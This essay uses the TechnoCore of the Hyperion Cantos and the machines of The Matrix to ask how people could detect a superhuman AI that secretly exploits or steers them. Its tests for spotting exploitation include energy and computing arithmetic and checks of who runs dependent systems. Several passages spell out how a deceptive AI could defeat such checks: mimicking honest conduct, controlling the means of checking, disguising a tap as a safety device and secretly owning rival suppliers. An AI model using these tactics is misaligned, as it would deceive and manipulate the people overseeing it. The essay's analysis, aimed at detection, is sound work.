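# Hidden exploitation behind apparent human freedom: AI in science fiction, and how it could be detected

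## The question and the two main stories

Some science fiction describes people who believe they live freely while intelligent machines secretly use them. Some of these people know that the machines exist, while others believe they live in a world without any. The best-known examples of such machines are the TechnoCore, a society of artificial intelligences in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos*, and the machines of the film *The Matrix*. Both stories raise the question of how people could detect this exploitation if an AI far more capable than any human said it left them alone and their lives looked free.

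Fiction is useful here because the plot eventually reveals whether the humans are being exploited. A reader can apply a test using only the evidence the characters have, then compare the result with the ending. The stories cannot show how likely hidden exploitation is, because their writers invented both the deception and how it was discovered.

### Terms

Non-interference means that the AI neither steers people's lives nor takes anything from them. An AI that took nothing but quietly arranged who married whom would be interfering, and so would one that never influenced a decision but drew power from people while they slept.

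Disguised management means steering what people do or choose while letting them believe they decide for themselves. Disguised extraction means taking something useful from people, such as energy, computation or labour, without their knowledge. Both require secrecy. A tax office takes money and a traffic light steers drivers, but neither counts because everyone knows about them and can object.

People have apparent autonomy when they believe they govern their own lives, whether or not they do. The term can apply equally to people an AI leaves alone and people it exploits. A survey that asked citizens whether they felt free would measure only apparent autonomy.

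The baseline for judging whether the AI harms or benefits people is how they would have fared had it never been involved. Two other comparisons are easily confused with this one. The first is between life now and life before the AI arrived, but much might have improved since then anyway. The second is between life now and what would happen if the AI vanished tomorrow. A heavy drinker who stops overnight may feel terrible for a week, but that doesn't show that drinking was good for them. Similarly, a society that would collapse without its machines might still have been better off if it had never come to rely on them.

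### Two questions, four combinations

Taking and steering are separate matters, and an AI might do either one without the other.

| Does it take anything? | Does it steer anyone? | Name | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Non-interference | A neighbour waves over the fence and keeps to the other side of it. |
| No | Yes | Disguised management | A parent asks a small child, "The red coat or the blue one?" The child, busy choosing, does not notice that going out without a coat was never on offer. |
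| Yes | No | Disguised extraction | A neighbour runs a hidden cable from the house next door. The householder lives as before and pays for two homes. |
| Yes | Yes | Both together | The maker of a free phone game times the rewards to keep players coming back, and sells the record of their habits. |

The parent with the two coats means well, and the child stays warm, so management can be present without harm. Only a comparison with the baseline can show whether it does harm. The hidden cable shows that extraction needs no control over the victim as long as the current flows whatever the victim does. Steering the householder would then waste effort and add to the risk of discovery. But once the householder thinks of moving away or calling an electrician, the neighbour has a reason to start influencing the householder's decisions.

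The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is an extreme case of taking and steering together. It makes an infected ant climb to a suitable height, then sprouts from the ant's head and scatters spores. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, an essay on an internet forum, describes this fungus and proposes widening the term "parasitic AI". Adele Lopez had used the term for AI systems that reinforce their users' delusions, and the essay would have it also cover systems that use humans as "mere means". The essay also points out that the ant fares no better if the fungus has no mind. Similarly, the definitions above depend on what happens to people and what they know about it, so we can ask whether an AI takes or steers without first settling whether it is conscious.

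### The Hyperion Cantos

Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos* consists of four novels: *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion*, and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). In the first two books, humanity has lost Earth to a black hole and spread over more than 200 planets, most of which belong to an interstellar state called the Hegemony. Human-built AIs have peacefully seceded from human control and formed the TechnoCore, or Core. They now advise the Hegemony's government through an AI Advisory Council, according to SuperSummary's study guide, and they run the farcasters, the portals through which citizens step from one planet to another.

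Hegemony citizens regard this as a good bargain. They live several times as long as their ancestors, and a neural implant gives them any information they want. Auramo (2013), in *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*, remarks that humanity seems to have got what it always wanted "without any obvious repercussions". The citizens do not think they understand their partners. Marszalski (2015), in *Humanity's Transhuman Future and the Ethics of the Other*, describes sovereign AIs that cooperate with the human government through avatars, for motives that remain obscure. According to Otero i Besolí (2024), in *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, humans do not know the Core's goals, although their government depends on its advice and predictions in every matter. The citizens know that the Core has private business, but they wrongly assume that it does not involve them.

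The Core secretly uses human brains for its own computing, so that people become what Auramo calls "organic hard drives". It also steers humanity on the largest scale. The Consul, a diplomat and one of the main characters, reveals that elements of the Core planned the loss of Earth, which official history treats as an accident, together with human accomplices in the young Hegemony government, and that they had worked out the exodus in detail decades ahead. The Core belongs in the last row of the table above.

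Most citizens know nothing of this. Meina Gladstone, the head of the government, knows enough to complain of "the inertia forced upon us by the Core", in a passage Auramo quotes. The fullest account comes from an AI called Ummon, who tells the detective Brawne Lamia that the Core enslaved humanity with "devices you could neither build nor understand". Ummon compares them to the beads, rifles and blankets that white settlers gave to the Sioux.

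One complication is that the Core has no single will. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, lists three factions. The Volatiles want to be rid of humans, the Stables want to go on living alongside them, and the Ultimates would step aside for a new order if its terms were negotiated. A Stable's assurance of goodwill could be sincere and still be false of the Core as a whole.

The other complication is that the Core and humankind both benefit from the arrangement. Webb writes that the AIs evolved in symbiosis with humankind, and that the farcaster system "both aided and enslaved humanity". According to Ummon, the Volatiles even see humankind as the parasite. Showing that people lose by the arrangement would therefore require estimating how they would have lived without the Core, not just showing that the Core takes something from them.

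*The Fall of Hyperion* ends with the destruction of the farcasters and, as far as anyone can tell, of the Core. The last two novels take place nearly three centuries later, when the Catholic Church has become the dominant power in human space. The Church offers believers resurrection through the cruciform, a parasite that revives its dead host. The Core has survived and supplies the cruciform. A reader who stopped after the second book would know about Ummon's confession and the victory, but would wrongly believe that the exploitation had ended.

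### The Matrix

*The Matrix*, written and directed by the Wachowskis, opened in American cinemas on 31 March 1999. Two sequels followed in 2003 and a third in 2021. The hero is Thomas Anderson, a programmer in an unnamed city in 1999, known to other hackers as Neo. He learns that the real year is about 2199 and that his city does not exist. In the twenty-first century, humans lost a war against their own intelligent machines. During the war, humans blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, so the machines began growing humans in pods and harvesting their bodies' energy. To keep these captives quiet, the machines feed their minds a simulation of the late twentieth century called the Matrix.

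Nearly everyone in the simulation believes that the year is 1999, that their surroundings are real, and that humans are the most intelligent beings around. They have no opinion about how the machines treat them because they have never heard of the machines. Only people who have left the simulation and the residents of Zion, an underground city founded by free humans, know the truth. Inside the simulation, the machines rely on Agents, programs in human form that hunt anyone who threatens the system.

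The machines in *The Matrix* steer people by designing the setting in which they make every choice. People choose their own jobs, friends and breakfasts, and these choices are real within the limits of the simulation, but none of them affects the outcome the machines care about, which is that the body stays in its pod. The parent with the two coats uses the same method. *The Matrix* therefore belongs in the last row of the table as well.

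The two deceptions differ in depth, which affects the tests people could use. A Hegemony citizen knows the Core exists and can at least ask what it wants, look for someone who has studied a farcaster, or compare life on worlds with and without portals. A person in the Matrix has no suspect to investigate. Any instrument they use is part of the simulation, as are the laboratory and the colleagues who check the reading. Neo starts with little more than a feeling that something is wrong, and he learns the truth only because people from outside come looking for him.

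### Why good behaviour settles so little

Watching how the Core behaved would have revealed little about whether it was honest. For as long as anyone could remember, it had given useful advice and kept the portals running. An honest AI would have done the same, but so would a sensible deceiver, because visible misconduct would put its supply at risk. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation, and a long record of good conduct is about equally probable under both. Such a record does rule out a clumsy or impatient exploiter.

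A more capable deceiver is harder to detect because it can copy honest behaviour in finer detail and foresee which checks people will think of. It may also control the means of checking. Hegemony citizens look things up in the datasphere, the network where the Core's AIs live, so a citizen researching the Core would be doing it where the Core has the advantage.

Asking the AI directly does not help much either, because an exploiter and an honest neighbour would both deny the charge. A confession like Ummon's is stronger evidence, since an honest neighbour has no exploitation to confess, but Ummon is on one side of a quarrel among the AIs and may have something to gain.

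The opposite mistake, treating good behaviour as proof of cunning, is just as serious. No observation could count against this suspicion, because good and bad behaviour would both confirm it. An AI that really did leave people alone could never clear itself, and people might throw away something valuable or start a war over a false suspicion. A fair test must be one that an innocent AI could pass.

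The neighbour with the hidden cable illustrates such a test. Years of friendly greetings reveal nothing about the cable. The electricity meter is much more informative because it would normally register any current the neighbour takes. The householder can switch off every appliance and see whether the dial still turns. If it stands still, that counts in the neighbour's favour, though not conclusively, since a skilled thief might have tampered with the meter or might stop drawing current whenever the householder's lights go out. It is useful to look where exploitation would force a deceiver either to act differently from an honest neighbour or to lose something by acting the same.

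The tests below move from what people can work out from a distance to what they could learn by opening up the machine.

1. What would the machines gain from people? An AI with no use for human bodies or brains has little reason to farm them.
2. Who runs the systems that people depend on, and could people run those systems themselves?
3. Would people do better without the machines, taking the baseline as the comparison?
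4. What happens to people who refuse the arrangement or try to leave it?
5. What could people on the inside discover, and how should they weigh it?
6. What can researchers learn by examining a real AI system directly?

Many people in these stories are content, and some might choose to stay as they are even if they knew everything. Whether contented people can still be victims of exploitation is an ethical question that no measurement can answer. The answer determines whether an AI could use their happiness as a defence.

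## What the machines would gain from people

An AI that secretly uses people must want something from them, so the first test is to work out what that could be and whether the AI would gain more than it uses up in getting it. People can do this on paper, without the AI's cooperation, if they know roughly what a human body or brain supplies and what it needs to stay alive. *The Matrix* suits this test because one of its characters gives figures for what the machines gain.

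### The energy farm

The origin of the farm appears in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of nine animated shorts produced by the Wachowskis. In the two-part short "The Second Renaissance", humans build a race of robot servants, and in 2090 a domestic robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who had threatened it. A court rejects its plea of self-defence, and governments begin destroying robots everywhere. The surviving robots establish their own nation, Zero One, whose industry soon ruins the human economies. The human nations blockade it and then bomb it with nuclear weapons. In the war that follows, the humans black out the sky but still lose.

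Some humans side with Zero One and, when the sky goes dark, offer the machines their own bioelectric energy. The machines accept, then start using prisoners of war in the same way. After their victory they build power plants of human bodies, and then the Matrix. The machines therefore extract energy openly at first and disguise the extraction only when they build the simulation.

Neo hears about the farm from Morpheus, the rebel captain who frees him. In the transcript in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus describes endless fields where machines grow human beings, and recalls watching them liquefy the dead to feed the living. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, quotes the figures from the same speech. Morpheus credits each person with a greater electrical output than a 120-volt battery, and with more than 25,000 BTUs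 of heat. Together with "a form of fusion", this gave the machines all the energy they would ever need. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules.)

### The sum

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts. In someone lying still, nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson gives a similar figure, 80 to 100 watts, in StarTalk's *Into The Matrix with Laurence Fishburne*, an interview with the actor who played Morpheus.

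The machines could turn only a little of that heat into electricity. A heat engine needs a temperature difference to run, and even a perfect one can convert no more than 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature) of the heat it receives, with both temperatures in kelvins. A body is at about 310 K and a cool room at 293 K, so the limit is 5.5%, or about 5 watts per person. A power station that burned the food directly would generate much more electricity.

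| What the machines do with 97 watts of food | Electricity or work they get |
|---|---|
| Burn it in a power station at 40% efficiency | 39 watts |
| Feed it to people and put their muscles to work at 25% efficiency | 24 watts at most |
| Feed it to people and run a perfect heat engine in a room at 20 °C | 5 watts |
| The same in a room at 27 °C | 3 watts |

The figure for muscles uses the efficiency that Wheeler gives for the human body. It is generous, because people in pods do not pedal.

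A planet without sunlight would be very cold, which would make a heat engine running on body heat more efficient. But even a perfect engine would need surroundings at about −87 °C, close to the lowest temperature ever measured in Antarctica, to match the power station's 39 watts. The cold would also help the power station.

Better engineering could not make the farm a net source of energy. Even if the machines captured every joule of body heat, they would recover only the energy they had supplied as food, and would still need more to run the pods and the simulation. Tyson advises the machines to use the food themselves and cut out the "literal middle man".

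Feeding the dead to the living barely changes this. A body of 68 kilograms that is 15% fat stores about 390 million joules in the fat, and perhaps half as much again in protein. That would feed one living person for about ten weeks. If people live for seventy years, the dead can supply less than 0.3% of the food. Crops cannot supply the rest under a black sky, so the machines must make it with energy from somewhere else, presumably the fusion that Morpheus mentions. A contributor to Mike Brotherton's blog (2009) observes that converting energy from one form to another always loses some of it, usually a large part. Machines with fusion would do better to use its energy directly. One gram of deuterium and tritium, the fuel most fusion projects plan to use, releases about 340 billion joules, which is more than the 214 billion or so that a person eating 2,000 kilocalories a day consumes in seventy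 years.

Morpheus's figure of 25,000 BTUs equals 26 million joules, but he gives no period of time. If he meant per day, each captive would produce 305 watts, about three times what the diet above provides, and would have to eat some 6,300 kilocalories a day. Kevin Carr, whom Wheeler quotes, puts the real figure at 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day. Morpheus would be right if he meant the heat a person gives off in a little over three days. His comparison with a 120-volt battery is even less informative, since voltage alone does not determine how much energy a battery holds.

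Heat alone doesn't explain why the machines would choose people, because any large animal gives it off. Wheeler suggests cows, which live on plants and don't rise up against machines. A herd of cows also wouldn't need a simulated civilisation to keep it quiet. The machines should therefore be after something that people have and cows lack.

### Brains as processors

The most obvious thing for the machines to use is the human brain, as the TechnoCore does in the Hyperion novels. Neil Gaiman used the idea in "Goliath", a short story set in the world of *The Matrix*, which he wrote for the film's official website after reading the script, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. The fan site PopApostle says the story's hero seems to believe that the people in the pods serve as memory chips for a worldwide computer. *Matrix Comics*, a page about the comic version on the fan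 site Matrix Resolutions, treats it as fact that the captives supply memory and processing as well as power, with each person acting as one neuron in a giant brain.

Whether human brains would be worth maintaining as computers depends on how much computing they do, and estimates vary widely. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His estimates from the workings of neurons ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. For comparison, Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts.

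The brain runs on about 20 watts, but it needs the rest of the body, so a fair comparison counts the whole body's 97 watts. On Carlsmith's middle figure, a person then does four or five times as much computing per watt as the chip. On the low figure the chip is about twenty times more efficient, and on the high figure the person is more than four hundred times more efficient. Brains could therefore be worth farming, unlike bodies, but the machines of the film have had until 2199 to improve their chips, and a fivefold lead disappears once chip efficiency has doubled a little more than twice.

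These numbers overstate how much computing the machines could get from a brain, because Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does, not how much a brain could compute for someone else. Most people need several minutes and a pencil to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The machines would have to use brains for things brains do well, such as recognising a face or having an idea, and the brains in the pods are already busy doing those things in their simulated lives.

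The machines might find spare brain capacity while people sleep. They might also use the work people do in their simulated lives. Neo is a programmer, and the machines could order software they need from his employer. They would then be extracting his labour without tapping his neurons, and he would see only an ordinary customer.

In *Why do the machines need humans?*, the screenwriter August (2009) proposes that the machines use the captives as a "fleshy cloud computer" to keep the Matrix running. By itself this would be circular, because the Matrix exists to keep those same captives quiet, and without them the machines wouldn't need it. August's new version of Morpheus's speech gives the machines a better reason, which is that they need the human ability to imagine and create in order to evolve.

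### Did the studio replace processors with batteries?

Many fans believe that the Wachowskis first wrote the captives as processors, and that studio executives made them change this to batteries because they thought the idea was too hard for audiences. Wheeler reports this as a persistent rumour, and the evidence for it is poor.

The entertainment site Screen Rant quotes the Wachowskis as saying in the DVD commentary for the *Ultimate Matrix Collection* that they "originally had a different idea", but they did not record a commentary for that set. The Digital Bits, reviewing the discs, lists one commentary by the philosophers Cornel West and Ken Wilber and another by three film critics who disliked the film. According to Integral Life, the Wachowskis kept their interpretation to themselves because they feared it would turn into dogma. They did write an introduction to the commentaries, so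 the remark may have come from somewhere else in the set. Even if it is genuine, it doesn't specify what the different idea was.

"Goliath" is better evidence, because Gaiman had read a script and Author Wars' *Goliath* dates the story to 1998, before the film opened. He may have found the processors in that script, or he may have seen the problem with batteries and fixed it himself, as other people did. In *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, posted on 10 April 1999, ten days after the American release, Jim F. (1999) replied to a man on a mailing list who had already turned the batteries into processors as his own "protective rewriting" of the film. Neither mentioned a studio, and Jim F. guessed that the screenwriters had borrowed the idea from the Hyperion novels and simplified it. Ten years later, August also offered brains as his own fix and mentioned no earlier draft. Since people keep arriving at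 the processor version independently, its popularity is weak evidence for a lost script.

The rumour fits the film's reputation in Hollywood. Lana Wachowski told Probst (1999), in *The Matrix: Welcome to the Machine*, that people had found the script "too complicated and too dense". She was talking about the whole script, though, and in the same article the cinematographer Bill Pope describes the captives as batteries without hinting that they had ever been anything else. Textual Variations' *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels* reports the film's editor, Zach Staenberg, recalling that after a successful test screening the studio asked only for a cut of five to ten minutes. The studio could still have made an earlier request about the script, but Slaughter Free America's *Animals in The Matrix* reports looking for evidence of one and finding none.

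In the *Matrix* films, the machines do want energy from people. Screen Rant recounts that in *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), people have become free to leave the simulation, and the resulting power shortage starts a civil war among the machines.

### The farm as a symbol

This arithmetic may not matter. Tyson, who calls *The Matrix* his favourite film, objects to the batteries but gives the film a "hall pass". When Morpheus holds up a battery, the audience understands at once that the machines are using people up. An explanation of neural computing might not make that clear so quickly. An essay in the Australian magazine Overland finds a "post-industrial virtualised capitalism" in the film and connects its mixture of human and machine with social media and covert data-mining.

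In *The Matrix, or, The Two Sides of Perversion* (1999), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek argues that the machines cannot be keeping people for energy, because they could easily have found a more reliable source that needed no virtual world. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, he proposes that they feed on *jouissance*, an enjoyment so intense that it shades into suffering. He also argues that the film's great revelation, the image of people lying helpless in pods while an all-powerful system lives off them, is the fantasy that sustains our ordinary lives, and that Neo does not wake up from anything when he sees it. A writer in the film journal Senses of Cinema calls the paper "rather dismissive".

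Žižek's answer explains why the machines keep people instead of cows and why they give them lives. *Resurrections* comes close to it, since Neo and Trinity, the woman he loves, generate far more electricity when the machines place them near each other. But *jouissance* has no unit, so nobody could work out how much of it the machines need or check whether any is missing, and it cannot serve as a test. Both symbolic readings still suggest more things to look for, because an exploiter might want people's attention, their emotions or a record of what they do, and an electricity meter would not detect any of these.

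### When the sum does not work out

A newcomer to Zion who hears Morpheus's speech and works through the physics would find that the farm loses energy. Morpheus's explanation must therefore be mistaken or incomplete, but the machines do farm people. Morpheus has seen the pods, and what he saw is much better evidence than his explanation of it. The calculation leaves open what else the machines might get from people.

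Wheeler ingeniously suggests that the machines used captured humans for power to give every one of them a purpose, however little power they produced. In *The Matrix Revolutions*, a program explains that the machines delete any program without a purpose. If the same law applied to the captives, the machines would have had to kill them all, and some machines would have fought to prevent it. Using them for power also kept a species that had already tried to wipe the machines out locked up. Wheeler admits that the Wachowskis may not have had this in mind, and his suggestion is hard to reconcile with the power shortage in *Resurrections*, since he supposes that the machines could live on fusion alone. But keeping the humans could still be worth a loss of energy if it served these other ends.

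Screen Rant mentions two other fan theories, though it says *Resurrections* rules them out. In one, the machines use the simulation to study the human brain. In the other, humans designed the Matrix to save their species from extinction, which would make it something like a nature reserve. Its inhabitants would still be victims of disguised management, but nobody would be farming them for profit. The same failed calculation is compatible with the Matrix being a prison, a legal dodge, a laboratory or a rescue.

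Failing to find a way the AI would gain from using people should therefore shift our opinion only a little. Suppose we look hard and find none. If the AI is leaving people alone, we might expect this result nine times in ten. If it is exploiting them, we might still expect it half the time, because an AI far cleverer than we are could have uses for people that we would never think of. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under the two hypotheses, would be 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8, so the odds that the AI is innocent would not quite double. These figures are invented, but the ratio can be large only if we are confident that we would have recognised the AI's reason for exploiting people.

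Evidence that the machines could gain from exploiting people would not prove much either, since many people could profit by robbing their neighbours and never do it. But knowing what the machines could gain would help investigators decide where to look. If the machines want body heat, they need a supply of food and somewhere to keep the bodies. If they want computation, signals must pass in and out of people's heads.

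A deceiver could defeat the test by hiding what it needs or what it knows how to do. In 1850 uranium was mainly used to colour glass, so anyone who found a stranger hoarding it would have suspected that the stranger made glass. The deceiver could also deliberately spread a bad explanation. Once physicists had shown that human batteries cannot work, a witness who had really seen the pods would sound like a crank. People inside the Matrix also cannot fully trust the physicists' calculation, because the machines chose the laws of physics that experiments there reveal.

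## Who runs the systems people depend on

Investigators who can't guess what an AI wants from people can look instead at what it provides. For each system that people rely on, they can try to find out who builds it, who understands it, who could switch it off, and whether the supplier gets anything back through it. The farcasters in the Hyperion novels are a good example, because citizens of the Hegemony walk through them every day without knowing how they work or what else they do.

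### The bargain with the Core

The Core's AIs had seceded several centuries before the story begins, and nobody in the Hegemony had learned where the Core physically was. People met its members only as avatars or in virtual reality.

The Core gave humanity the farcaster, a portal that reduced a journey between stars to one step. Human scientists had already invented the Hawking drive, which moves ships faster than light, but a traveller's family could still wait years during a voyage. Chachra (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)*, compares using a farcaster to taking the subway across town. The planets with portals formed the WorldWeb, or Web, which had more than a hundred billion inhabitants, according to a literary agent in a passage that Auramo quotes.

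These people arranged their lives around the portals. The poet Martin Silenus once owned a house with thirty-eight rooms on thirty-six worlds, including a guest bathroom on an open raft in an ocean. Planets specialised too. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, Renaissance Vector was a planet-wide city, and Renaissance Minor was the farming world that fed it.

Webb notes that the Core also operated the fatline, the system that carried messages faster than light. The neural implants that connected citizens to the datasphere also served as identity papers, and Otero i Besolí points out that people without one could not travel between planets or use most vehicles. One character says that being on a planet where the implant cannot connect is like being "blind and deaf".

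Meina Gladstone saw the danger, and she blamed people as much as machines. She held the Core responsible for humanity's "inertia", but she also deplored her citizens' "fatal attraction to the toys granted us by our own creations". Silenus, for example, chose to put his bathroom on another planet.

### Three plans for humanity

The Core's three factions had different plans for the people who used its portals. TV Tropes sums up the plans as "spare" for the Stables, "kill" for the Volatiles and "don't kill right now" for the Ultimates. The Ultimates wanted to keep people alive at least until the Core finished building the Ultimate Intelligence, a machine so powerful that characters in the novels compare it to God. That machine could then decide what to do with humanity.

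Webb describes the Ultimates as ready to make way for a negotiated order, while Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* describes them as indifferent to humans and interested only in knowing everything. These descriptions are compatible if the Ultimates cared about the new machine and little else. According to Auramo, the Ultimate Intelligence would destroy the AIs that came before it, so the project threatened its builders too.

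The Stables, the faction friendliest to humans, still worked against a rival Ultimate Intelligence, a god that humanity would produce in the far future. Webb reports that they built the Keats cybrids, artificial people with the personality of the poet John Keats, as bait and a trap for Empathy, one part of that intelligence, which had fled back through time.

For a long time the Core's three factions held one another in check, and to outsiders the stalemate looked like a stable partnership. To judge whether the Core meant well, a Hegemony official would have needed to know which faction ran the portals and whether that could change. By the end of *The Fall of Hyperion*, Gladstone believes the Volatiles and the Ultimates have a joint plan for the people they intend to keep.

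### Brains in transit

According to TV Tropes, the Core used people travelling through farcasters as parallel processors. It split large calculations into pieces and ran them in many human brains at once. The computing served the Core's own projects, above all the Ultimate Intelligence.

A passage Auramo quotes from the novel supports this account. Gladstone explains that the Core has no more use for the Web, and that the Volatiles and Ultimates will keep "a few million slaves penned underground" on nine planets. They will use the slaves' synapses for "what computing needs remain", which implies that the Web had met those needs until then.

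By a rough calculation, a few million slaves could replace a hundred billion travellers. If every citizen went through a portal ten times a day and the Core got a quarter of a second of brain time from each passage, it would collect 250 billion seconds a day. About 2.9 million slaves working around the clock would supply the same amount.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle estimate used earlier for the Matrix, the brains the Core uses together match the output of about 1.3 million Nvidia B200 chips. A society of superhuman AIs could presumably build that many. Either the Core wanted something that brains do better than chips, or the story has a milder version of the problem with the human batteries.

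A quarter-second gap would also be noticeable, since anyone filming a friend walking through an open portal would see the friend vanish for about six frames. If the Core took only a thousandth of a second each time, an ordinary camera would probably miss it, but the whole Web would then provide no more than 11,600 brains' worth of full-time work. The Core could avoid this trade-off only with another trick, such as making time pass differently inside the portal.

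The Core needed its victims only to travel, so it had an interest in how they lived. A population that stayed at home would have been useless to it. The Core benefited from a house with rooms on thirty-six worlds because the residents travelled between worlds as they moved from room to room.

### Forecasts and a false invasion

The Core steered the government partly through its forecasts. Shmoop reports that it could predict 98.9995% of human events up to two hundred years ahead. A politician would need a very good reason to overrule an adviser with that record. But accuracy is weaker evidence of forecasting skill when the forecaster can also cause the events it predicts, for example by starting a war it has forecast. A fair audit would have counted only the forecasts whose outcomes the Core could not influence, and there can't have been many of those in the Web.

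The Core could not account for the planet Hyperion in its predictions. Hyperion had no farcaster, and it contained the Time Tombs, structures travelling backwards from the future. Both the Core and the Ousters wanted control of the Tombs. The Ousters were descendants of people who had left for deep space and altered their bodies to live there. They travelled in fleets called Swarms.

TV Tropes describes how the Core turned the Hegemony against the Ousters. The Core first provoked the planet Bressia into secretly attacking a Swarm, so that the assault on Bressia that followed looked like unprovoked savagery. It also hid fake Swarms around the Web. When Gladstone moved to bring Hyperion into the Web, the real Ousters invaded the planet to keep the Core from getting the Tombs, and the Hegemony sent its fleets to fight them. The fake Swarms then attacked the Web, which had few ships left to defend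 it, and destroyed worlds including Heaven's Gate and God's Grove.

At this point the Core offered the Hegemony a bomb that worked like its deathwand, a weapon that killed people without leaving a wound and had no effect on plants, animals or objects. The bomb would kill every human within several light-years, and the Core urged the Hegemony to use it against the Ousters at Hyperion.

Gladstone's government faced an enemy that seemed to be exterminating whole worlds. Ordinary weapons had failed, and an old ally was offering one that would work. Ministers could have reasoned carefully and still chosen what the Core wanted, because the Core had arranged the facts they were reasoning from. They would also have remembered the decision as their own, which makes this a pure case of disguised management.

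The Hegemony would have gained nothing by using the bomb as the Core advised. In the confession that Auramo quotes, the Consul calls the Ousters the only group of humans that the Core did not dominate. The bomb would have killed the people best placed to show that humanity could manage without the Core.

### Switching it off

When Gladstone considered war with the Core, its representative told her that this would be "like a fish declaring war on water". The representative also compared it to a driver attacking his vehicle because of an accident somewhere else. Gladstone replied that her grandfather had once fired six shots into the family vehicle when it wouldn't start.

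The remark about the fish accurately described the Hegemony's position, and it should have alarmed everyone who heard it, because a supplier that tells its customers they cannot live without it is describing its power over them, whatever its intentions.

Gladstone eventually found out that the Core was behind the invasion and that it lived inside the farcaster network, in what the SF Encyclopedia calls its "quantum-level interstices", or tiny gaps. Citizens had been passing through the place where the Core lived on their way to work. Gladstone ordered her forces to destroy the network immediately. General Morpurgo, whose official orders were to take the bomb to Hyperion, timed his passage so that he and the weapon were inside the network when it collapsed.

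The harm was enormous. In the passage Auramo quotes, parents who had gone to work on another planet and would normally have been home that evening were suddenly eleven years away. Children at school a few minutes from home would be adults before they saw their families again. Wealthy people listening to Gladstone's speech in different rooms of the same house found themselves light-years apart.

Some people died within the first hours. TV Tropes mentions a religious leader who had prepared for the end of the world by building a comfortable shelter deep inside a mountain. Portals were its only way in or out and also supplied its air. Riots broke out across the former Web, and Gladstone let a mob kill her as partial penance for what she had done.

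The Hegemony could destroy the farcasters but not run them, so Gladstone couldn't dismiss the Core and keep the farcasters open under human engineers. Closing them over ten years while people moved home would have given the Core ten years to respond. A less determined leader might have learned everything she did and left them on, which is how dependence on this scale can protect an exploiter even after its victims discover the truth.

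### How this differs from ordinary trade

Ordinary trade makes people dependent too. Few city dwellers could grow their own food, and hardly anyone could build a telephone. For years a single Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but nobody took this as proof that it was secretly exploiting its customers. Billions of people would also come to depend on an honest AI that offered something as useful as a farcaster. Dependence alone is therefore about as likely with an honest supplier as with an exploiter.

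Chachra compares the fall of the farcasters with March 2020, when the pandemic halted most civil aviation. Chachra's family, friends and colleagues live all over the world, and for fifteen months Chachra saw the closest of them only on a screen. The comparison shows how a network can let people scatter and then strand them. But video calls kept working during the pandemic because the companies that ran them did not depend on air travel. Airlines also still had their pilots and mechanics and resumed service when governments allowed it, whereas no human engineer could reopen a farcaster after the fall.

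Several further facts help to separate the Core from an ordinary supplier.

| What to check | An ordinary supplier | The Core |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone else inspect or build the product? | Rivals buy one and take it apart. | By the AI Ummon's own account, humans could neither build nor understand the Core's devices. |
| What does the supplier get? | A price that the buyer knows and can refuse to pay. | Brain time that travellers did not know they were giving. |
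| Is there a fallback? | Something slower or dearer that people still know how to use. | Ships that took years to make the same journey. |
| Who gives advice about the product? | Sellers, but also competitors, critics and former customers. | The Core, which also supplied the forecasts and the weapon. |
| What does the advice lead to? | Sometimes to buying less. | More portals, and a war against people who did without them. |

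Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An AI might keep the design of a portal secret because the same physics could be used to make a terrible weapon. It might be the only supplier because nobody else is clever enough to build one. Even hostility to a competitor is weak evidence of exploitation. In 2001 the American government openly objected, for military reasons, to Europe's plan for Galileo, a satellite navigation system that would be an alternative to GPS, but Europe still built it.

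The second row of the table matters most because if investigators could account for everything that entered and left a farcaster, they would know whether it was taking anything. Without such an account, they could still ask why the Core put so many resources into maintaining a network for a species it didn't need. It might have done so in exchange for peace, or because it liked people. A good answer would have to be specific enough to check.

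Besides answering questions, an innocent Core could have taught human engineers to build a portal from raw materials and run it without the AIs' help. It could also have agreed to close the network for one day a month, so that people kept their ships in repair and grew some food at home. An honest supplier would lose little by either measure, while an exploiter would lose a day's computing every month and risk an engineer finding the tap.

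A clever exploiter might agree to both and cheat. It could teach the engineers a design in which the tap looked like a safety device, and they would discover this only if they left the part out and the portal still worked. If people demanded a second supplier, it could set up three that competed on price and secretly own them all. It could even run the fallback. A monthly closure would prove little if the emergency ships had navigation computers from the Core.

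### People outside the network

People who live without a system are the hardest for its supplier to exploit through it. They may also remember skills that everyone else has forgotten. The Hegemony had some of these people in the Outback, its thinly settled frontier, where planets such as Hyperion had no farcaster portals. Their survival showed that people could live without farcasters, but it didn't show what was being taken from farcaster users elsewhere.

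This group shrank as the Web grew. The ocean planet Maui-Covenant governed itself while it was remote, and its settlers lived peacefully with dolphins, talking to them through simple translation devices. The Consul's grandfather blew up the planet's first farcaster portal to keep the Hegemony out, but the rebellion failed. Once the portals opened, people could travel between the islands and every other world in the Web. Chachra describes how tourism and extractive industry overran the islands. Otero i Besolí recounts that the dolphins killed themselves, and quotes the Consul's memory of waves grey with their bodies.

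Human tourists and companies did most of the damage to Maui-Covenant, and they might have done the same if an honest AI had built the portals, so the damage is weak evidence against the Core. But each time a planet joined the Web, there was one fewer planet where people knew how to live without it.

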